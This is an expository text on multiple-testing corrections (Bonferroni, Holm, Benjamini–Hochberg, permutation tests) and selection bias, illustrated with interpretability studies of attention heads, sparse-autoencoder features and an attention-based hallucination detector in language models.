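Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The investigators reported that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. This was one of 15 comparisons of what happened to patients after treatment began, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni keeps three of the nine results, for allergic reactions and two aspects of bleeding, but not the one for deaths. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the result for deaths, because its p-value is the fourth smallest and the threshold for that rank is 0.013.

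The guarantee is an average over many repetitions of the study. It does not mean that 5% of any particular list is false, or that each finding on the list has a 95% chance of being real. The findings with the largest p-values are usually the least secure, and they make the list partly because the other results are strong. If 100 of the 5,120 comparisons in a scan had extremely small p-values, the next p-value would only need to be below about 0.001, a threshold roughly 100 times looser than Bonferroni's.

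The choice of family tends to matter less for Benjamini–Hochberg than for Bonferroni. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) reanalysed a 1979 study of childhood lead exposure that measured three groups of outcomes, such as intelligence scores and teachers' ratings of behaviour, with 35 outcomes in all. Correcting for the family-wise error rate gave six findings when they treated each group as its own family, but only two when they treated all 35 outcomes as one. Benjamini–Hochberg gave nine findings either way. A researcher scanning heads faces the same choice between correcting each statistic separately and correcting all of them together.

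### When the tests are not independent

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, which attention heads are not. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a high result on a test with no real effect must never make high results on the other tests less likely. To state this exactly, let X be the full list of test statistics, and let D be any set of outcomes that a list cannot leave when its values increase. Then for every test i with no real effect,

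P(X ∈ D | Xᵢ = x)

must not fall as x rises. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no statistic without a real effect is negatively correlated with any other.

A researcher can sometimes arrange this by choosing the direction of each test beforehand. For example, if the researcher predicts that wrong answers will have higher entropy and a lower largest attention weight, the two test statistics tend to rise together. But most scans test for a difference in either direction. For two-sided tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli needed stronger assumptions, and they left open how widely the guarantee holds.

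For all other cases, they proved that the procedure works under any dependence if the researcher first divides q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This version is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so q drops from 0.05 to 0.017 and only the smallest p-value passes. The second smallest would have to be below 0.0034.

For 5,120 tests the sum is 9.12, so the threshold for the smallest p-value is about nine times stricter than Bonferroni's. The thresholds become looser than Bonferroni's only from the tenth-smallest p-value onward. A researcher who expects fewer than ten findings would do better with Bonferroni or Holm, which also work under any dependence and offer a stronger guarantee. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that the worst case, which requires the full division, comes from a rather bizarre pattern of dependence that is rare in practice.

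Correlated heads make the results of ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg harder to interpret, even when the procedure keeps its guarantee. Suppose a scan with no signal has 5,120 statistics, made up of 512 groups of ten exact copies. The procedure produces false positives in only 5% of such scans, but each of those scans has at least ten.

### One real head among thousands

Benjamini–Hochberg has more power than Bonferroni when there are many real effects to find. Its threshold for the smallest p-value is q/m, the same as Bonferroni's, and that threshold loosens only if other p-values are small too.

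If only one of the 5,120 statistics reflects a real signal, any other small p-values are due to luck. Suppose the real one has a p-value of 0.000015, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of about 0.00001. It passes Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least one no-signal statistic has a p-value below 0.00002, which has about a one in ten chance of happening. With 20 answers per group and independent statistics, a single head with a true d of 1 has about a 5.2% chance of passing Benjamini–Hochberg, compared with 5.0% for Bonferroni.

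If a tenth of the statistics, 512 of them, instead have a true d of 1, Bonferroni would find about 26 of these on average. Benjamini–Hochberg would have a cut-off near 0.0025 and find about 250 in total, including 12 false positives. It would have almost a 50% chance of detecting each real effect, with the same sample size and effect size as before.

Benjamini–Hochberg can miss weak effects even when there are many of them. In the earlier example where all 5,120 statistics had a true d of 0.2, about 480 would have p-values below 0.05, compared with the 256 expected if none of the effects were real. The estimated false share at that cut-off is therefore 53%. Lowering the cut-off typically would not bring that share down to 5%, so Benjamini–Hochberg would usually detect none of the 5,120 real effects.

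A researcher therefore needs some idea of how common the effects are before expecting much from Benjamini–Hochberg. The procedure is suited to finding a signal that many heads share and that is fairly strong in each, but it helps little in finding the one head that does a particular job.

### An audit of 24,576 features

This choice came up in two 2026 studies of neural networks. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for differences in GPT-2 small's internal activity between its right and wrong answers. They scanned features from a sparse autoencoder instead of attention heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Automatic labels describe what each feature seems to respond to.

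The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts by varying the names, places, objects and wording. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each of 24,576 features in one layer, they averaged the activity over the last three tokens of each prompt and used a t-test to compare the prompts the model got right with those it got wrong.

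They chose Holm over Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to read the description of each surviving feature by hand. A false positive would waste their time and might lead them to invent an explanation for something that wasn't there. With this many tests, Holm is practically the same as Bonferroni. Its threshold started at about 0.000002 and had risen by less than 1% after 146 features had passed. At that point, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would have been about 145 times looser.

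Even when a feature passes such a strict test, we still know little about what it does. The top feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", had a d of 2.93 and was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on only 19 of the other 255. The feature does differ between right and wrong answers in these prompts, so the Holm correction did not let through a false positive, but the difference comes from one word.

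Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the feature might be causing the errors, so they removed its contribution from the model's activity on the 45 prompts about keys. If the feature had been the cause, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.

They also generated new sets of prompts with different random seeds. Across five sets, including the original, the model failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts about keys, but this feature ranked first in only one set. The features that ranked first in the other sets had all been in the top five of the original scan. The original top ten were nearly tied, with values of d between 2.66 and 2.93. A correction cannot determine their order because it tests each feature against zero, not against the other features.

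When they left out the prompts about keys, only 5 features passed the Holm correction instead of 146, and the largest d was about 1.40. Part of this drop must come from the smaller sample, as only 19 wrong answers remained. But the drop also suggests that most of the original findings reflected the same word, and that 146 was a poor estimate of the number of separate discoveries.

### A census of attention heads in video models

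In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that pass information between frames in video-generating models. They asked which of these heads learn to concentrate on a few frames during training. They measured concentration as one minus the normalised entropy of a head's attention over 16 frames, so a higher value means more concentrated attention.

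They trained models of three sizes, three times each, and measured every head at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For each head, they tested whether its path over training followed one steady trend or had a bend. They computed the p-value by comparing the path with 20,000 simulated paths that had a steady trend plus random noise. A head counted as a finding if it passed Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 within its run and its concentration rose by more than 0.1.

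Ha and colleagues chose this rule after seeing the results for the middle-sized models (760 million parameters). They registered it before looking at the largest models (1.03 billion), so only the runs of the largest models and later runs count as a test. The table below gives the number of heads that passed each part of the rule.

| Run | Heads | Benjamini–Hochberg alone | Increase above 0.1 alone | Both | Benjamini–Yekutieli and increase |
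|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million, A | 448 | 232 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| 760 million, B | 448 | 226 | 69 | 23 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion, A | 588 | 369 | 153 | 75 | 33 |
| 1.03 billion, B | 588 | 496 | 44 | 26 | 20 |

Benjamini–Hochberg alone kept between 50% and 84% of the heads. Also requiring the minimum increase cut this to between 4% and 13%, partly because the test detects a bend in a head's path. A head can have a clear bend and still change very little, or become less concentrated, as most heads did in the first of these runs.

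The p-values were also too small. The simulated paths treated the checkpoints as evenly spaced, although the gaps grew during training, and further checks suggested that the test found bends too often. Ha and colleagues therefore do not claim a false discovery rate of 5% and use the test only to screen for candidates. Switching to Benjamini–Yekutieli reduced the counts but did not fix the p-values, because that procedure allows for dependence between tests but still needs valid p-values.

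Even with perfect p-values, the combined rule would have no known error rate, because Benjamini–Hochberg controls the share of false positives in the full list, not in a shorter list picked from it by another criterion. A list of 232 heads with a 5% false share would contain about 12 false positives. If those 12 had large increases, they could make up most of the 16 heads that remained.

The minimum increase has its own weakness because many heads fell close to 0.1, and small differences between training runs moved them above or below it. This helps explain why one of the largest models had 75 findings and another had 26. The two runs had nine heads in common, compared with about three expected by chance, and six of the nine were in the first block of layers. Within that block, the overlap was no greater than chance. Ha and colleagues conclude that heads in the first block tend to specialise,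 but that a given head number has no fixed role across training runs.

A minimum effect size was useful here because so many heads passed the statistical test. It would remove no more heads in the scan of 40 answers, because any head that passes Bonferroni there already has an observed d of at least 1.61, well above any sensible minimum.

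## A search over 1,089 locations in a language model

A researcher can shuffle the labels and repeat the scan to measure how high the best result can be by chance. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the overlap between heads. Robbani (2026) used it in *Readable, Faithful, Used* when searching for where the language model Mistral-7B represents people's demographic identity.

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, asking a model to answer as, say, a Democrat in their thirties. The model's answers tend to differ much less between groups than real people's answers do. Robbani wanted to know whether the model lacks information about how the groups differ, or has it but doesn't use it.

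### Locations, groups and fidelity

A location is a point in the model where a researcher can read a list of numbers while the model processes a prompt. Robbani read 1,089 of them at the last token of each prompt. Of these, 1,024 are the outputs of attention heads, with 128 numbers each. A head's output is the information it passes on, which is different from its entropy, a description of where it attends. Another 32 locations are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, the other main component of each layer. The remaining 33 are readings of the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

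The labelled examples were 169 demographic groups, or cells, from Pew surveys of Americans. Each cell combines two attributes, such as race and religion. The cells fall into six types, and Robbani scored each type separately, so each search had only 18 to 33 cells. Robbani described each group to the model in four wordings, or templates, and averaged the resulting numbers.

Robbani scored each location by computing two distances for every pair of groups. The survey distance measures how much of one group's answers would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other group's, averaged over up to 300 questions. The model distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two groups' lists of numbers. The location's fidelity, ρ, is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances. It is 1 if both distances rank the pairs of groups in the same order, and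 about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The 18 groups defined by age and party form 153 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each group appears in 17 of them. An ordinary p-value for the correlation would therefore be far too small, even for a single location.

### The maximum-statistic permutation test

A maximum-statistic permutation test deals with both the overlapping pairs and the many locations. It takes five steps:

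1. Run the whole scan with the real labels and record the largest result.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leaving the model's numbers as they are.
3. Repeat the whole scan with the shuffled labels and keep only the largest result.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Count the number of shuffles, k, whose largest result is at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is then

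p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

In Robbani's search, a shuffle might pair the survey answers of older Republicans with the model's numbers for young Democrats. In the simulated scan of 40 answers, about 63% of shuffles would produce a best d of 1.30 or higher, so this test would give a p-value of about 0.63 instead of 0.0002.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. If there is no signal, the real result is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genetics papers used k/B instead, which gives a p-value of zero when no shuffle beats the real result. A p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. If a researcher runs a separate test with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes with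 no signal will get a p-value of zero.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no shuffle repeats another or the original arrangement. Repeats make the p-value slightly too large, but they hardly matter for 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, which can be arranged in about 138 billion ways.

The permutation test accounts for correlation between heads because each shuffle reassigns the examples' labels but keeps each example's measurements together. If ten heads are near-copies, they remain so after every shuffle, so their statistics rise and fall together and produce a large result by chance only slightly more often than one head would. In the version of the simulated scan where 5,120 statistics behave like 500 independent ones, the test would require a d of about 1.37, compared with 1.61 for Bonferroni.

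A researcher can also use the shuffled maxima to test every head. Any head whose score exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima counts as a finding, which gives a family-wise error rate of 5%. A false positive can occur only if the highest score among heads with no signal passes the threshold, and the shuffles measure how often that happens.

Westfall and Young (1993) showed that this threshold is also a shortcut for a much longer procedure, which Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) describes. In that procedure, a head counts as significant only if a joint test is significant for every set of heads that includes it. This is infeasible for 1,024 heads, which form 2^1,024 − 1 sets. But if the joint test uses the largest result in each set, a head that passes the threshold for all heads also passes the threshold for any smaller set that includes it, so one threshold is enough.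 Holmes and colleagues introduced permutation tests to brain imaging in 1996, and Nichols and Holmes (2002) wrote a practical guide with free software, *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, which Robbani cites for the test.

The statistic should have a similar spread at every head when there is no signal. With raw differences in entropy, the threshold for every head would depend mostly on the noisiest ones. d largely avoids this because it divides the difference by the standard deviation.

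### How much the best results shrank

Robbani shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and rescanned the 1,024 heads each time. The best head under shuffling had an average fidelity of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group, and the 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. The best head under the real labels had a higher fidelity in all six types.

This test does not correct the size of the maximum, so Robbani also estimated fidelity in two other ways. The first was to choose the best head on three templates and score it on the fourth, rotating through all four. The second was to choose the best head on a random half of the groups and score it on the other half, repeating this 200 times and taking the median.

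| Type of group | Groups | Best head, selected | Permutation p | Scored on fourth template | Scored on other half of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.74 | < 0.0005 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.68 | < 0.0005 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.60 | < 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.61 | < 0.0005 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
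| Race and religion | 30 | 0.45 | 0.0155 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The selected maximum exceeds the held-out values by 0.05 to 0.24. The gap is widest for race and religion, where the split-half value is less than half the maximum. When Robbani repeated the search on three versions of a second model, race and religion was also the only type that failed the permutation test, with p-values of 0.15, 0.062 and 0.096.

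The fourth template gives weaker protection against chance matches than splitting the groups does, because the groups and their survey answers stay the same. A head that matches these 30 groups by luck will probably match them again when the prompt is reworded. Rewording can also hide a real but fragile signal. The best head for race and religion had a fidelity of 0.45 under one template and 0.16 under another. Splitting the groups tests the head on new ones, but half of 18 groups is only nine, or 36 pairs, so any single split is very noisy.

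The splits also indicate how reliable the choice of head is. For religion and party, the search selected L11H16 in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, it selected no head more than 22 times. Robbani calls the choice of head for race and religion a lottery, even though that type passed the permutation test.

L11H16 kept appearing among the top ten heads, so Robbani tested it alone in all six types. With 1,000 shuffles per type, every p-value was below 0.001, and Robbani reports that all six survive a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. But the smallest valid p-value from 1,000 shuffles is 1/1,001, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives more than 1. The results could survive only if the p-value was set to zero when no shuffle matched or beat the real result, the mistake that Phipson and Smyth warn about. A valid test would need at least 20,479 shuffles to pass the correction at the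 0.05 level.

The shuffled maxima provide an answer without that many. L11H16 had a fidelity between 0.47 and 0.67 in five types, above the highest of the six thresholds, 0.46. In the sixth type, race and religion, its fidelity was 0.33, just below the lowest threshold, 0.34, so the evidence for this head covers only five types.

Robbani also compared heads with the residual stream, which researchers usually read. The best of 1,024 heads has an advantage over the best of 33 readings even if heads are no more informative, so Robbani added 1,024 random combinations of the residual stream, each with 128 numbers, and chose the best of each kind in the same way. Heads still did better in five of the six types. For religion and party, the held-out fidelity was 0.44 for heads, 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the random combinations.

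### When shuffling is invalid

Permutation tests assume that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that rearranging them does not change the joint probability distribution of the data (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). The data need not be normally distributed, but exchangeability can fail in several ways that matter for language models.

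The groups may differ in something other than the label. Suppose that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that a head's entropy rises with length. Shuffling breaks the link between label and length, so the real labels will separate the answers by entropy better than the shuffled ones do, even if the head has nothing to do with errors. As *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* points out, a significant permutation test shows only that the groups differ in some way.

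To adjust for length, the researcher can use the Freedman–Lane procedure, one of the two that performed best in simulations by Winkler and colleagues. The researcher predicts entropy from length alone, shuffles the residuals, and adds the predictions back. For each shuffle, the researcher then fits a model with both length and the label and records the result for the label. The p-values are approximate because the researcher must estimate the effect of length.

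Robbani's groups have a similar problem. The prompts for two groups that share a religion have a word in common, and the groups may also have similar opinions. A head could score above the shuffled results just by detecting similar words. To check this, Robbani measured word similarity with a separate language model and removed its contribution from the correlation. For education and income, the fidelity of L11H16 fell from 0.67 to 0.35. It remained clearly above chance in five types, but for race and religion it was 0.23, with a p-value of 0.056.

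Exchangeability also fails when several measurements come from the same source. Suppose the 40 answers are five attempts at each of eight questions. If some attempts at each question are right and others wrong, the researcher can shuffle labels within each question. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* does this for brain scans, shuffling labels only within a recording session. If the model gets four of the questions right every time and the other four wrong every time, the researcher has to shuffle whole questions. There are 70 ways to choose four questions out of eight, so the p-value can't be below 1/70, or about 0.014, however many times the model answers each question.

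### 240 items from 12 pairs

Robbani ran into this problem when testing whether the model uses its information about groups. Robbani used activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal numbers with those from another prompt. The prompt asked the model to answer as a member of one group, but at the token that states the person's identity, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer with those from a prompt about a second group. If the model uses this information, its answers should move towards the second group's real survey answers.

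For each of the six types, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions each, or 240 items. Items from the same pair share the same two identities, so whatever is peculiar to those identities affects all 20. If two items from a pair have a correlation of r, the average over all 240 is only as precise as an average over

240 / (1 + 19r)

independent items. At r = 0.2 this is 50, and at r = 1 it is 12. Treating the items as 240 independent pieces of evidence is an example of pseudoreplication, which makes p-values too small.

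Robbani therefore averaged the 20 items in each pair, leaving 12 numbers, each comparing the patch with a control patch at a random layer. If the two patches have the same effect, each number is as likely to be positive as negative. Twelve signs have 4,096 (2¹²) combinations, so Robbani could compute the result for all of them instead of a random sample. For each combination, Robbani applied the same signs to all 32 layers and kept the largest result, which corrected for the search over layers. Flipping signs does not require normal data, but Winkler and colleagues note that the distribution must be symmetric.

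| Type of group | p, flipping 240 items | p, flipping 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.0150 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.0355 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.1425 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.1770 | 0.524 |

The results in both columns are corrected for the search over layers. With individual items, four of the six types appear to have a layer where patching works, but none do with pairs.

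One narrower result, at layer 11, remained significant. Robbani had already singled out that layer because it contains L11H16, so testing it needed no correction for the other 31 layers. The p-value for race and ideology was 0.0020, which passes a Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests Robbani ran at layers 11 and 1. It would not pass if the correction also covered 24 earlier patching tests on three of the types, because the threshold would then be about 0.0014.

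The earlier tests suggested that patching worked better where fidelity was higher. The strongest effect at layer 11 was for age and party, but its p-value rose from 0.0027 to 0.019 when calculated over pairs instead of items, and it was not significant after a Holm correction. After extending the tests to all six types, Robbani found the clearest effect in race and ideology, which has the second-lowest split-half fidelity. Robbani concludes that a model can arrange groups faithfully without using that arrangement in its answers. The evidence is fairly weak, since a test with 12 pairs could easily miss a real effect in the other types, and the model may spread the information over several layers. Testing more pairs would help much more than asking more questions about the same 12.

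### Heads in the same layer

Pseudoreplication can also arise when a researcher treats heads as the sample. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) studied retrieval heads, which copy needed information from earlier in a text. Among other things, Bayram examined whether these heads differ from others in the size of their query weights, which help determine what a head attends to.

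Bayram identified 42 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B as retrieval heads. Their query weights were larger on average (d = 0.47), and a t-test that treated every head as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. But heads in the same layer receive the same input, and query weights can vary with depth. Bayram therefore shuffled the retrieval labels only within each layer, which kept the number of retrieval heads per layer fixed. The p-value rose to 0.43, so the difference was about what one would expect from the layers the retrieval heads were in.

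Two other results held up under the same test. In OLMo-2-7B, d was 0.50 (p = 0.0001), and in Qwen2.5-7B, d was −0.49 (p = 0.0003). All three effects are nearly the same size, so a reader could not have identified the unreliable one from d.

Shuffling within layers still assumes that the heads in a layer are interchangeable. This is doubtful in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where groups of seven heads share some weights. Bayram found that retrieval heads were spread across these groups, averaging 2.1 in each group that had any, so the shared weights are less likely to explain the result.

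### Shuffling the analysis choices

A permutation test can also correct for choices in the analysis, as long as the researcher repeats them in every shuffle. A researcher who tried 36 versions of a scan can run all 36 on each set of shuffled labels and keep the best result. This works only for choices the researcher remembers and can write down as a rule.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) studies 192 heads from six layers of Gemma 4 31B. It scores each head on how strongly the head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. Separately, it trains a small add-on that lets the same layers perform four non-language tasks, such as copying strings of bits, and removes one head at a time to see which matters most.

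Four of the heads that mattered most were also among the 38 with the highest word-matching scores. If the two measurements were unrelated, the probability of all four being in the top 38 would be

C(38, 4) / C(192, 4) = 0.0013

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four heads from n. But Bektursun had three scores to choose from and could have drawn the line somewhere other than 38. To allow for this, Bektursun kept the four heads fixed, shuffled the scores among all 192 heads 10,000 times, and looked for the best match each time. Allowing a cutoff of 30, 38 or 50 raised the p-value to 0.0037. Allowing any of the three scores as well raised it to 0.0133, ten times the original figure.

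The shuffles also did not account for the choice to count only four of the five heads that ranked first or second on at least one task. The fifth, L28H2, ranked only 114th in word matching. Bektursun reports that counting all five raises the original p-value from 0.0013 to 0.006, but does not combine this with the choice of score and cutoff. If the three scores are independent, the combined p-value is about 0.05. Bektursun also shuffled scores across the six layers, although three of the four matching heads are in layer 27, so the p-value might rise further if the shuffles stayed within layers.

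## A hallucination detector built from 50 labelled answers

A researcher who wants a working detector can test the chosen heads on answers that were not used to choose them, instead of correcting for the search afterwards with a permutation test. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* with TOHA, a detector that averages one attention statistic over at most ten heads. They designed it for models that answer from a supplied text, such as a news article, and they count an answer as a hallucination if the text does not support it. They report that 50 labelled answers are enough to choose the heads, although their main results use 100.

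### The length of the shortest forest

For each head, TOHA treats the tokens of the prompt and the answer as points in a network. The distance between two tokens is one minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention puts tokens close together. TOHA then sets all distances within the prompt to zero and finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. Mathematicians call this a minimum spanning forest. The head's score is the average length per answer token:

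score = (total length of the links) / (number of answer tokens)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, A, B and C. A puts a weight of 0.7 on one prompt token. B puts 0.6 on A and at most 0.2 on any prompt token. C puts 0.5 on a prompt token and very little on A or B. The shortest forest links A to the prompt (length 0.3), B to A (0.4) and C to the prompt (0.5). The total is 1.2, so the score is 0.4.

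The score is zero if links with an attention weight of one connect every answer token to the prompt, and it approaches one as those links weaken. Bazarova and colleagues therefore expected higher scores for hallucinations. They ignored distances within the prompt because they suspected these mostly add noise. When they included those distances, the AUROC on one set of questions fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another.

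### Choosing up to ten heads

TOHA chooses its heads with a small set of labelled answers, called the probe set:

1. Compute every head's score on every answer in the probe set.
2. For each head, subtract the average score on grounded answers (those the text supports) from the average score on hallucinated ones.
3. Rank the heads from the largest difference to the smallest.
4. Average the scores of the top N heads, for each N from 1 to 10, and compute the AUROC of each average on the probe set.
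5. Keep the N with the highest AUROC.
6. Score new answers by averaging over those N heads.

Heads rank highly only if they score higher on hallucinations, so the direction of the effect is fixed. The ranking does not divide the difference by the standard deviation, so heads whose scores vary a lot have an advantage.

Steps 2 to 5 all use the same answers, so the AUROC on the probe set can be badly inflated. Suppose a model has 1,024 independent heads with equally variable scores, and none of them carries a signal. With 100 answers, half of them hallucinated, the top head would typically have an AUROC of about 0.67 on the probe set. The average of the top ten would reach about 0.88, because averaging cancels much of the noise within the hallucinated answers and within the others, but keeps the chance difference between the two groups. With 50 answers, these figures rise to 0.74 and 0.95.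 On new answers, both detectors would score 0.5. Real heads overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, but a high AUROC on the probe set is still weak evidence that a detector works.

The same effect can lead step 5 to keep too many heads, because averaging more of them raises the probe-set AUROC even when they are all noise. That could make the detector worse, but it would not inflate its score on new answers.

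### Results on separate answers

Bazarova and colleagues set aside 25% of each data set for testing and repeated the whole procedure on five splits. The table below gives the average AUROC on the test answers. CoQA, SQuAD and MS MARCO contain questions, while CNN/DM and XSum contain news articles to summarise.

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
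| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.87 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.77 | – | – | 0.69 |

The choice of heads does not inflate these figures, because the test answers did not influence it. TOHA works well on CoQA and SQuAD, but it never exceeds 0.69 on summaries, and 0.56 is only slightly better than guessing. Bazarova and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are harder to detect in long answers, where they make up only a small part of the text.

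Choosing a few heads was a good use of 100 labels. For LLaMA-2-13B, Bazarova and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on the same number of answers. On CoQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 and TOHA's was 0.92, although the two were almost equal on CNN/DM. Some slower methods did better than TOHA. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other answers from the same model, reached 0.95 on CoQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B when it used 20 other answers, compared with 0.84 for TOHA.

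The test set does not protect against choices the researchers made before they split the data. In preliminary experiments, they compared their score with six other attention statistics on CoQA and MS MARCO, which also appear in the main results. If they chose the score because it did best there, its results on those data sets could be slightly inflated. This can't explain the gap for Mistral-7B on CoQA, where a classifier using their score had an AUROC of 0.98 and the next best had 0.77. For LLaMA-2-7B on MS MARCO, the gap was only 0.02 (0.75 versus 0.73).

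The labelling may matter more. For CoQA and SQuAD, the researchers labelled an answer as grounded if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as a hallucination if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. Answers that partly matched the reference met neither rule. This probably removed many of the hard cases, so TOHA might do worse on a model's unfiltered answers. Testing on the same filtered data can't reveal this problem, or whether the detector is responding to something that merely correlates with the label, such as length.

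Bazarova and colleagues also tested whether TOHA beat each of eight other detectors across the 21 combinations of model and data set in the table. All eight p-values were 0.0016 or lower. But the combinations share five models and five data sets, and the test treats them as independent, so these p-values are probably too small.

### Heads that recur across data sets

The test results support a claim about the detector. A claim about particular heads needs other evidence, and Bazarova and colleagues offer several kinds.

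They found that the same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in LLaMA-2-7B, separated hallucinated from grounded answers well on three data sets. If the top ten heads on each data set were drawn at random from 1,024, the expected number on all three lists would be about 0.001. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because a head with highly variable scores can produce a large difference by chance on every data set. The difference would still have to favour hallucinations on all three, which has a one in eight probability by chance.

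The TOHA paper also tested heads in Mistral-7B on data sets other than the one used to choose them. On CNN/DM and XSum, these heads did not do significantly worse than heads chosen on the same data set, with p-values between 0.13 and 1. This is weak evidence that the heads transfer, because comparing five runs with five others has little statistical power. TOHA also performs worst on these and a few other data sets, so there was little performance to lose.

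The most useful evidence comes from heads that the researchers chose without any hallucination labels. Many of the heads that TOHA selects most often are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern in the text and help the model repeat what followed. Bazarova and colleagues averaged the scores of the four strongest copying heads in each model and got these AUROCs:

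| Model | Data set | Heads chosen with labels | Four copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The labels added almost nothing in LLaMA-2-7B but raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.12 in Mistral-7B. The results for copying heads don't have the usual selection inflation, because the ranking used no labels. But they are not completely independent of the labels, since the researchers thought of using copying heads after seeing which heads TOHA selected, and then tested the idea on the same data sets.

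These results suggest that copying heads as a group behave differently when a model hallucinates, which is more plausible than three or four specific heads having a special role. It is less clear how the difference arises. Bazarova and colleagues found that in the selected heads, hallucinated answers often attend strongly to the first token of the prompt, as copying heads do when they find nothing to copy. But strong attention to any prompt token should shorten the forest and lower the score, and the scores from these heads are higher for hallucinations.

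### Correlations in selected voxels

If Bazarova and colleagues had reported the AUROC on the probe set, they would have used the same data to select a result and to measure its size. This mistake, called circular analysis, became a public controversy in brain imaging in 2009.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked why so many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Random error in either measurement lowers the correlation a study can expect to find. The upper limit is the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. A measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. If brain activity has a reliability of 0.7 and a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the limit is about 0.75.

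Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 papers. More than half had computed a correlation in every voxel, kept the voxels above a threshold, and reported the average correlation in only those voxels. In a study of 16 people with a threshold of p < 0.001, every voxel that passes has a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, whatever the true value is. A scatter plot of the selected voxels will look convincing for the same reason.

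Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find where a correlation exists, as long as the researcher corrects for the number of voxels. On this view, the reported correlation only describes a result that has already passed a test. They accepted that these correlations are biased upward, but estimated from Vul and colleagues' survey that the bias was only about 0.12.

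As the critics say, a corrected search can establish that a correlation exists. But the correction does not remove selection inflation, and many readers would take a reported value of 0.8 as the true correlation. The figure of 0.12 may also be too low for small studies, because it comes from comparing circular analyses with other published correlations, which could also be inflated if journals preferred significant results.

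### Genes chosen before cross-validation

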